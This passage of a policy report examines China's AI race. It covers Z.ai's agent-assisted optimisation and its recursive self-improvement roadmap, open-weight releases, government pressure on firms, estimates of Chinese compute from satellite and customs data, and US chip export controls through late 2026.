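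Z.ai's result concerns the software that runs its models for customers. In September the company's chief scientist, Tang Jie, described how his team moved GLM-5.3-Flash onto a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese AI chips, which had little memory, slow connections between them and poor documentation. The team used an AI agent running on GLM-5.3, a closely related model, to look for bottlenecks, propose fixes and write some of the code. Within two weeks the system was handling all customer traffic, with about three times the throughput of the first working version.

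Tang found that the agent usually got stuck because it could not identify why a change had made things worse, and seldom because it could not write the code. A 20% drop in throughput does not show which part is at fault, and a full test took hours. His team therefore built small, quick tests that the agent could call at any time. Some checked whether a calculation was correct, some measured where the time was going, and others compared options under given conditions. Using these tests, the agent traced one delay to a software lock that the system never released, and fixing it cut the overhead of moving data from over 30% to under 1%. The agent also found code that computed the same value four times, and its rewrite ran 1.71 times as fast.

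Tang's summary in Ifeng's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) ("Tang Jie posts: Zhipu has achieved the smallest loop of RSI") was that "we are still far from recursive self-improvement, but the smallest loop already exists." People still set the goals, build the tests and review every risky change. The threefold gain is also less impressive than it sounds, because a first version on unfamiliar chips is usually slow. Ifanr's *刚刚，智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* (2026) ("Zhipu releases its first RSI result") reports that human engineers worked on the system too, so the agent's share of the gain is uncertain. The agent made the model cheaper to run but no more intelligent.

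The plan is for each GLM model to train in an environment that the previous one built. It has three parts:

- Models would produce their own training data by competing with each other and checking the results, with people inspecting only samples.
- Agents would collect real tasks, attempt them and write the programs that check the answers.
- Models would keep improving the software that trains and runs them.

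Tang's result covers only some of the third part. Z.ai told the stock exchange that about 60% of the $5 billion it raised in September would go to its next models and a "fully self-training system", according to Reuters' *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion from new share, convertible bond sales* (2026). The filing does not divide that 60% between the two, and ordinary training may well take most of it, though Ifeng treats it all as money for self-improvement.

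Thirty-five Chinese researchers, some of them from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published a broader roadmap that month under the title *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises its five levels:

1. The AI carries out upgrades that people designed.
2. It finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
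3. It decides what to learn next.
4. It also decides how to adapt once people are using it.
5. It can redesign the process of improvement itself.

The researchers sorted 491 existing papers into these levels. About three-quarters fell into the first two and 5.9% into the fifth. A paper can explore one small piece of the Level 5 idea, so these papers don't show that anyone has a working Level 5 system. Nobody has yet shown gains that continue from one generation of models to the next. The researchers expect the fastest progress in programming, where tests return results within minutes. Robotics and medicine will take longer because experiments there are slow and expensive.

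Experiments elsewhere have had similar results. Wang Lingyi (2026), in *递归自我改进：AI 已经走到了哪一步？* ("Recursive self-improvement: how far has AI got?"), reviews the field up to late November and counts self-improvement as real only if the change lasts and the improved system takes part in the next round. The closest case is an experiment called Self-Rewriting, in which a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own parameters. It improved for eight rounds in a row and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen. Smaller models gained nothing or damaged themselves. In other work that Wang cites, checking whether the changes had helped accounted for 75% to 94% of the total cost.

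The same review makes MiniMax's claim that AI writes 80% of its new code look less dramatic. AI writes over 75% of production code at Google, but only 11.9% of code changes there go through with little human involvement. Chinese companies plan to build a model that trains a better successor on its own, but so far they have shown only that AI can speed up parts of their engineering.

Tang calls self-improvement a critical path to AGI but warns that it will make human oversight harder, according to Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*. The September roadmap lets people set the goals, protect the tests and veto a release even at Level 5. But it presents self-improvement mainly as a milestone to reach, while OpenAI's policy treats fully automated AI research as a threshold at which the company would halt development until it had defined suitable safeguards. A written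 policy is useful only if the company follows it, but it gives outsiders a stated commitment to hold the company to.

### Why they give models away

Most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, while the largest American ones mostly do not. The simplest reason is that a company that is behind has less to lose. Publishing weights would give away OpenAI's lead, but it helps a start-up that few foreigners have heard of gain a reputation, as when R1 made DeepSeek famous within days.

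Open weights also remove the most obvious objection foreign companies have to using Chinese models. Many would not send customer records or source code to a server in China, where the authorities might obtain them. They can instead download the model and run it on their own machines, or rent it from an American cloud company, so the data never reach the developer. The model itself could still have hidden flaws.

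A company that releases an open model also gets free help. Outsiders adapt the model to new languages and jobs, find its faults and write software that makes it run faster, and the company can use what they learn. Z.ai's agent took the idea for one of its speed-ups from open code that included DeepGEMM, a library DeepSeek had published. Z.ai in turn contributed a fix for a rounding error to another open project. Companies that are short of chips have good reason to share such improvements, even with competitors.

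By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, more than of any other model family. This count comes from *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. Models from newcomers have also spread quickly. Within a year of their first release, Xiaomi's MiMo models were processing nearly a fifth of all the text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). A model from the food-delivery company Meituan entered the top three there in the month it came out.

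These figures probably overstate the commercial success. Many of the variants are hobby projects that hardly anyone runs. OpenRouter mostly serves developers who like to compare models and prices, so its data are a poor guide to the companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Google. Low prices also explain some of the adoption. By Luong's figures, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost a quarter as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in January 2026 for a similar score on a combined index of benchmarks.

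Openness also has a cost for the developer, because anyone can sell access to an open model without paying for its training. The large companies were the first to keep some models closed. Alibaba released smaller Qwen3 models openly but kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, closed, and ByteDance sells its Seedance video generator as a hosted service. Both have cloud businesses that earn more when customers have to use the models through them. The start-ups will feel the same pressure once they have shareholders who ask about revenue. Still, Chinese developers had not broadly abandoned open releases by the summer of 2026, as Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July while preparing to go public.

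Chan proposes a policy shift toward closed models as a sign that Beijing has started to race for AGI. A government order to close models would be a strong sign, but if companies close their models one by one, they are more likely doing it to make money.

### What the state can do to a company

Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The rules require lawful training data and forbid a long list of political content. They can delay a product by months, as Baidu found. But they exempt research not offered to the public, so a Chinese developer can train a far more powerful model in its own data centre without this kind of approval.

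Officials have other ways to put pressure on a company, and they used several on Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Its Chinese founders had moved its headquarters to Singapore, and in December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. China's Ministry of Commerce announced a review in January, and in March the authorities told two of the founders not to leave the country. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Beijing could still act against the company after its move abroad because its founders and much of its early work were Chinese.

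The case shows that Beijing considers AI companies and their staff too valuable to let an American competitor buy them. It is weaker evidence about AGI, since Manus built its product on other companies' models and was not trying to train its own frontier model.

Chips may matter more for the companies that are aiming for AGI, and Beijing's limits on the H200 kept some chips out of their reach. The state is also an important customer and now owns a minority stake in DeepSeek. That stake does not let officials choose DeepSeek's research, but they could probably do so without one. DeepSeek's planned listing in Shanghai also needs approval from Chinese regulators.

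### Can a company race if its government does not?

In principle, Chinese companies can pursue AGI without a government programme, just as American ones can. Beijing has let Liang, Zhang and Yang state their goal in public for years. Their work also gives the government things it does want, such as cheap models for factories and a Chinese alternative to American software, so it has little reason to stop them.

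Chinese AI companies and their government come into conflict when pursuing AGI would require the government to give something up. A company in a hurry would buy every Nvidia chip it could get and accept foreign money on whatever terms were available. Beijing has restricted purchases of Nvidia chips and, in the case of Manus, shown that it will block foreign deals. So a Chinese company can pursue AGI without the government's encouragement, but it could not keep racing for long against the government's wishes. Nor could it hide from the state if it needed 100,000 chips and the electricity to run them.

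The companies are probably not in an all-out race either. Z.ai and DeepSeek have raised billions and are speeding up, but a company that thought the first AGI would decide everything would be unlikely to publish its best model for competitors to study. Chan notes that Chinese leaders do not predict AGI as soon as their American counterparts do, and that they seem to expect to catch up even if the United States gets there first. This attitude might change if a Chinese company caught up with the American leaders, because it would then have more to gain from secrecy and speed. Beijing would then have to decide whether to help.

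The number of Chinese developers also makes a national race less likely. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, while three companies largely make up the American frontier. If one Chinese company fails, others can carry on, and any of them could make an unexpected advance. But they all compete for the same researchers and scarce chips. A government determined to win would probably merge some of them or choose a favourite, and Beijing has done neither.

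American companies have much more money for all this. The gap is widest in data centres:

- In 2025 Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google made capital investments of at least $350 billion, compared with less than $40 billion by China's major cloud providers, according to estimates that Luong quotes.
- The Chinese figure is uncertain. The list of companies behind it does not mention ByteDance, and Bank of America had put Chinese AI investment for the year at up to $98 billion.

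The Americans therefore spent somewhere between three and a half and nine times as much, and they have planned large increases for 2026.

Among the specialist developers, the difference in new funding is smaller. DeepSeek's two rounds total roughly $23 billion in half a year, while in October OpenAI was trying to raise about $30 billion. But investors value the American companies far more highly. Kong gives an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion for Anthropic at its planned listing, at least twenty times DeepSeek's valuation before its October round. Anthropic could raise $23 billion by selling a stake of less than 2%, while DeepSeek has to sell a much larger stake to raise the same sum and may then be unable to buy the chips it wants.

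## How much computing power China has

China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and the United States has nearly three-quarters. Both figures are estimates, because companies keep their chip numbers secret and smugglers brought in some of the chips now running in China. Published figures for the capacity of China's data centres differ by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026).

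### Counting chips from the outside

The most direct method is to add up chip sales. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that produces much of the public data on compute, combines chipmakers' disclosures with analysts' estimates and customers' capital spending. It assigns all of Huawei's Ascend chips to China. But it tracks only five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), so its totals miss China's smaller chipmakers. Its April 2026 figures for who owns the chips also leave out smuggled ones. Both omissions understate China's computing power. However, counting sales can overstate the computing power in use, because a chip that Huawei has delivered may wait months before anyone switches it on.

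Newer estimates use customs records to track the chips. Companies in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, so trade records show where the chips go next, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* ("The US alone takes over 70% of global AI compute"). Smuggling makes these records unreliable. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Analysts noticed this gap by comparing the two countries' records, a method that would miss shipments smugglers hid from both customs services.

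Analysts can also estimate how many chips companies have bought by dividing their spending by the price of a chip. This works fairly well for the big American cloud companies, which publish their capital spending every quarter. As Everlyn and colleagues point out, it works badly in China because the largest tenant of data centres files no American-style annual report and several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. Even published totals include buildings and ordinary servers, and a Chinese buyer may pay far more or less for a chip than an American one.

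### From satellite images to H100-equivalents

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the capacity of Horinger, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia and one of the largest AI data centres in China. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment outside a building is a good guide to how much power the servers inside can draw. They identified the type, size and number of the cooling units, and left out one zone of the campus because its roofs had too few units for AI work. In the other zones they looked for signs that the buildings were running, such as water vapour above a cooling tower or coloured "ghosts" around fans that were turning as the satellite took the picture.

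Four buildings at Huawei's Horinger site had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. An image of a roof does not show how many racks are empty, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a running record of the site, applies a reported occupancy rate of 76%. Excluding one building that was not yet operating, that leaves about 170 megawatts.

Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales over time to work out which chips probably fill the racks, allowing four months between sale and use. They arrived at 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. To compare these with American chips, analysts convert both into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. They divide a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. The 910C comes out at about 0.76, so:

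105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100-equivalents

Huawei's 113,000 chips, including older models, have about as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, though the 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000. Nvidia's B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so some 32,000 B200s would match all of Huawei's chips.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns against comparing chips by operations per second alone. A chip also needs fast memory and fast connections to other chips, or it spends much of its time waiting for data. Z.ai's engineers had trouble with both memory and connections on their cluster of Chinese chips. The conversion therefore probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips somewhat.

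Some estimates start from a company's power use instead. For OpenAI, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* divides each year's added megawatts among the Nvidia chips on sale at the time. Assuming the wrong chip can make these estimates wrong. Horinger's 170 megawatts would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents if the buildings held Nvidia's latest chips, which is 2.5 times the actual estimate. The result also depends on whether the megawatts are a site's capacity or its average consumption, which is typically 60–80% of capacity.

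Satellite images can help estimate computing power only at sites that somebody has found. The satellite database described in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch's figures for Chinese clusters as a lower bound because so little information about them is public.

### The national shares

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs and production data that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute was higher in the first half of 2026, at 78%.

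China does better on other measures. 何 reports that it has about 18% of the world's AI chips, though many of them are weak. Measured by the power the chips draw, its share is around 11%, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects a rise to about 15% by 2031. The 11% figure comes from Epoch's ownership data, which exclude smuggled chips.

Smuggling is the largest known source of uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents entered China illegally through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total of roughly two million. The total would be about 1.6 million if smuggling was at the low end of the range, and about 2.9 million if it was at the high end. More recent evidence points towards the high end. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted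 Nvidia chips reached China. None of these figures includes capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Even the high figure is small by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had access to 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly as much as the median estimate for all of China. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so China has to build fast just to keep its share.

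### Horinger and Colossus 2

Cottier and Bye found that China's Horinger site had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They used a figure of 1.1 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2, which has since grown to nearly 1.5 million. Horinger now has closer to 5.5% of its capacity.

Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a slightly larger Chinese site than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, whose chips may belong to ByteDance. The table compares these two sites with the two largest American ones, using Epoch AI's latest figures.

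| Site | Country | H100-equivalents | Power for computing (MW) | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | United States | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene | United States | 1,019,000 | 824 | 1,240 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | China | 108,000 | 221 | 490 |
| Huawei Horinger | China | 81,000 | 170 | 480 |

The American sites get about 2.5 times as much computing out of each megawatt because they use more efficient chips.

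Epoch projects that both Chinese sites will grow, with the VNET site reaching 341,000 H100-equivalents in late 2027 and Horinger reaching 141,000 in early 2028. But Colossus 2 should pass 1.8 million in early 2027. Comparing the largest sites may exaggerate the national gap, since China could have more medium-sized sites that nobody has mapped. For training a frontier model, though, large sites matter more than total national computing power.

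### Who is spending what

The $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced for 2026 is a very large sum even for them. According to Epoch AI, from the third quarter onwards these four companies and Oracle were together on track to spend more on capital projects than their businesses brought in. They would then have to borrow or draw on savings to keep building.

Estimates for China are older and much lower. The highest estimate of all Chinese AI investment in 2025 is $98 billion. Even if that doubled in 2026, it would be less than a third of what the four American companies announced. ByteDance is the biggest unknown because it is privately owned and may be one of China's largest buyers of chips.

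China's government does not appear to be planning to overtake the United States in compute by 2030. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry aims for 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity by that year, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years. That is about $106 billion a year, and companies would probably have spent some of it anyway. If the target counts 16-bit arithmetic, it equals roughly ten million H100s, five times China's estimated total at the end of 2025. At its recent pace, the world's total would grow fivefold in about sixteen months. The ministry may, however, be setting a target it is sure to meet.

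The gap between individual developers is just as large. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI spent more still. MiniMax and Z.ai are start-ups, so the gap with Alibaba or ByteDance would be smaller. But the Chinese companies also have less income to pay for chips. The six leading ones earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

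### What the compute is for

A single training run needs much less compute than these totals might suggest. Epoch has estimated the operations used to train several well-known models, all of them now more than a year old:

- DeepSeek-R1: about 4 × 10²⁴
- OpenAI's o1: about 4 × 10²⁵ (speculative)
- OpenAI's GPT-5: about 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative)
- xAI's Grok 4: about 5 × 10²⁶ (speculative)

Training GPT-5 took about 16 times as much compute as training R1, and training Grok 4 took about 125 times as much. A bigger training run does not always produce a better model, and Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size.

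If all the chips at the Horinger campus worked on one model at 40% of their peak speed, they could repeat R1's training in about a day and a half, GPT-5's in 24 days and Grok 4's in six months. Real runs on Huawei's chips would probably be slower, and the campus most likely serves many customers. Still, China evidently has enough compute at one site to train a model on the scale of GPT-5, so a shortage of chips for the final training run cannot be its only problem.

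Developers use most of their compute for work other than final training runs. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between serving users and research, according to Epoch AI, and final training runs are only part of the research half. Experiments take up most of the rest of that half. Before a company spends weeks training a large model, its researchers train many smaller ones to compare designs, data and settings. They also have to repeat the promising tests at larger sizes, because an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one.

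When compute is short, experiments are the easiest thing to cut because they can usually wait. Paying customers complain at once if the service slows down, and a final training run cannot shrink much without producing a weaker model. Suppose an American company has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for customers, 10 for final runs and 40 for experiments. A Chinese rival with 20 units needs the same 10 to train a model of the same size and 5 for its smaller number of customers, which leaves 5 for experiments. It has a fifth of the American company's compute but can run only an eighth as many experiments.

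These numbers are invented, and companies do not always choose this way. Moonshot turned new customers away in July when it could instead have taken chips from its researchers. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so they have not given up on their own research. But each failed experiment uses a larger share of their computing power, so they can test fewer ideas and are less likely to be first with the next big one.

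The developers trying to build AGI also have access to only part of their country's computing power. Epoch AI found that, as of May 2026, the leading American developers did not use most of the world's AI compute, though their share was growing. China has less compute than the United States, and dozens of developers compete for it.

### Electricity

China's one clear advantage is that it is adding generating capacity on a vast scale. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that the added capacity could help China narrow the gap with the United States. Inner Mongolia, where both Chinese sites in the table are located, sometimes produces more wind and solar power than anyone can use, and data centres can absorb the surplus, as The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* reports.

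American companies struggle to get power quickly. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that the data center's owner installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi to get it running, possibly because approval was faster there. Such a company has the money and can get the chips, so every extra megawatt lets it run more of them.

Extra electricity is much less useful to a Chinese company that cannot get the chips to use it. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that China has over 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds, and that the United States will have 56 by the end of 2026. China's capacity is more than 40% of the American figure, but it has only about a seventh as much AI compute. Some of the difference arises because older data centres often lack the cooling that AI servers need, but most of it probably comes from the number and quality of the chips.

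To match Colossus 2, China would again be shorter of chips than of power. At Horinger's efficiency, 1.475 million H100-equivalents would need about 3.1 gigawatts, which is a lot but not out of reach for China. DeepSeek alone is planning a site of about one gigawatt in Inner Mongolia, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Matching Colossus 2 would also take over 1.9 million Ascend 910C chips, and Huawei had sold only 907,000 of them by the end of March 2026.

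Cheap electricity does not save much money either. Running Horinger's 170 megawatts of equipment at full power for a year at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $90 million, compared with the $6.4 billion that Epoch estimates the site cost to build. But because power is plentiful, a developer in China can fill a huge building with Huawei's inefficient chips without worrying much about where the extra electricity will come from.

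This advantage would matter much more if China could get enough chips, whether from Huawei or from abroad. It would also grow if American companies ran out of places to connect new sites. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and at that pace the largest would need about five gigawatts by summer 2028. China might be able to supply that much power sooner than the United States, but with chips like those at Horinger it would need 2.5 times as much power to do the same work.

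## US export controls and China's responses

China could power far more AI chips than it has, and since October 2022 the US government has tried to limit how many it gets. US rules restrict which chips companies may sell to China, and now also how much computing power Chinese companies may rent elsewhere. The Chinese government has added its own restrictions. By November 2026, about 600,000 Nvidia chips of a type the US had approved for sale to China were reportedly held in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not let them into the mainland.

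### How a chip control works

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules for chips and grants the licences. Whether a seller needs one depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going and where the buyer has its headquarters.

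The main measure of a chip's power is its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. A chip usually runs about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, and multiplying by the bit length cancels out this gain in speed. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published the Wuhan study, explains that a seller calculates TPP at every bit length the chip can use and takes the highest result.

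Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a full licence for export to China. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* gives the H100 a TPP of only 7,912, which is still over the limit. The article halves the speed to remove the effect of sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros, but the figure of 989 already excludes sparsity.

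Nvidia designed the H20 for China after Washington tightened the limits in October 2023. The chip performs about 148 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 148 × 16 ≈ 2,370. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 also face a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. According to CSET, a data-centre chip needed at least an expedited licence if it had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has 814 square millimetres of silicon, so its density is about 2.9. Its TPP is just under 2,400 and its density is just under 3.2, almost certainly by design.

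TPP says nothing about memory, though, and memory speed matters a great deal for running a finished model.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,370 | 4,000 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,800 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 4,800 |

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's computing speed, which makes it a poor chip for training frontier models. Its memory is faster than the H100's, however, so it works well for running trained models for customers.

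The buyer's headquarters matter because a Chinese company could otherwise order chips through a foreign subsidiary. In an example from CSET, two companies each want H100s for Saudi Arabia. Under the 2023 rules, the bureau would probably refuse a licence for a subsidiary of Alibaba and approve one for a subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud.

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, where American law would not normally apply. The United States extends its export controls there through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment. The rule also covers designs, so a Chinese company that designs a powerful AI chip with American software needs a licence to send the files to TSMC. A factory that ignored the rule could lose access to the American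 tools it depends on.

The weak point in the controls is that a factory cannot easily tell from a design file how fast the finished chip will be, and mostly has to trust its customer. Since 2023 the bureau has required factories to investigate any design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory beside an AI chip's processor.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

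The first version of the chip controls, issued in October 2022, required a licence only for chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon slowed the connections on its A100 and H100 and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. They were nearly as good for AI, and Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of them, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. The 2022 rules also restricted equipment for making advanced chips and barred Americans from helping certain Chinese factories without a licence.

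In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection test, which ended sales of the A800 and H800 to China. It also added the density and headquarters tests and extended the chip controls to 43 more countries. Nvidia responded by designing the H20 to comply with the new rules.

The next big change came in December 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment to China. A Chinese company that can make a decent processor still needs this memory to build a good AI chip.

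A month later, the outgoing Biden administration tried to extend its export controls to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted countries into tiers with different licensing terms and added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. American companies and friendly governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

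In April of the same year, Washington began to require a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion as a result. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Beijing was telling Chinese companies to avoid the chip.

In December 2025 President Trump offered China a much better one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the offer into effect on 15 January. Until then the bureau had presumed that it would refuse any licence for a chip as powerful as the H200. Now it would decide case by case, for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Those limits let in the H200 and AMD's MI325X and keep out Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The seller has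 to meet several conditions:

- American customers must not have to wait longer for their own orders because of sales to China.
- China may get at most half as many units of a chip as customers in the United States have received.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely.

Chips from Taiwan going to China therefore have to pass through the United States, where the government collects a 25% import tariff.

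The bureau kept its presumption of refusal for Chinese companies outside China. Alibaba could now hope to get H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou, but not for one in Malaysia.

The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers chips that Chinese companies rent remotely. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s, which would take about 15 months to train the 100-billion-parameter model used as an example earlier. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

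The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American buyers. It also formally abolishes most of the diffusion rule but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. So as of December 2026, Washington still blocks sales of the newest chips to China, allows some sales of an older generation and restricts large-scale renting everywhere.

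### How many chips China got

The number of ch
ips approved for sale to China does not show how many have been delivered. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) disclosed that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the bureau had approved more than 879,000. But AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that in July, six months after the rule changed, a senior Commerce Department official told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of the H200.

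Beijing held up imports of Nvidia's H200 chips until August, when it began to grant import licences case by case. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In practice this meant Hong Kong, which American export rules treat as part of China but which lacks the electricity to run so many chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

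Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of US-approved AI chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping the chips without explaining why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). According to the same article, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

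Nvidia's sales figure is hard to reconcile with the stockpile estimate. At about $27,000 per H200, its sales to China for the quarter would equal roughly 90,000 chips, while 600,000 would have cost $16 billion. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales to China, or perhaps the stockpile estimate is too high. Probably tens of thousands of licensed H200s are in use on the mainland.

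If the 600,000 figure is right, Beijing was keeping out chips equal to nearly a third of China's total AI compute at the end of 2025.

### The letter about Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the US government briefly applied export controls to AI models themselves. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic announced on 12 June that it had switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers because a government directive required it to suspend access by foreign nationals. A company that does not check its users' nationality cannot block foreign nationals without blocking everyone.

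Two weeks later the government let some American companies use Mythos again (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The Commerce Department then lifted the controls on both models, and customers began to regain access on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

The episode probably made little difference to China, since Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese-owned companies. But it set a precedent by treating the use of a model as something the government could restrict, whereas the diffusion rule would have controlled the export of a model's weights. Washington no longer has a standing rule on model weights, but it could send another letter at any time. A lasting ban on foreign access would make it harder for Chinese developers to use distillation, which means training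 one model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies would also lose most of their foreign customers.

### Gaps in the controls

Chip smuggling has grown sharply. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated in 2023 that 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were already in China. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled through 2025 is equivalent to 660,000 H100s. The two figures count different things, but that doesn't explain such a large increase.

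Typically, a company outside China buys servers, claims to be the final user and sends them on to China. The seller may be deceived or may choose not to ask where the servers are going. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says that some of Nvidia's licence requests relied on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to handle sales. The new licence requirement for Malaysia and its neighbours should make this harder, but a buyer can also lie on a licence application.

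When the bureau stopped Chinese subsidiaries from buying advanced chips in 2023, CSET pointed out that they could still legally rent them from other companies' data centres. It expected Washington to deal with this within a year, but Washington took three. In the meantime, the bureau issued guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and Beijing criticised the guidance. Liu (2026) reports in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that lawyers saw it as more a clarification than a new restriction.

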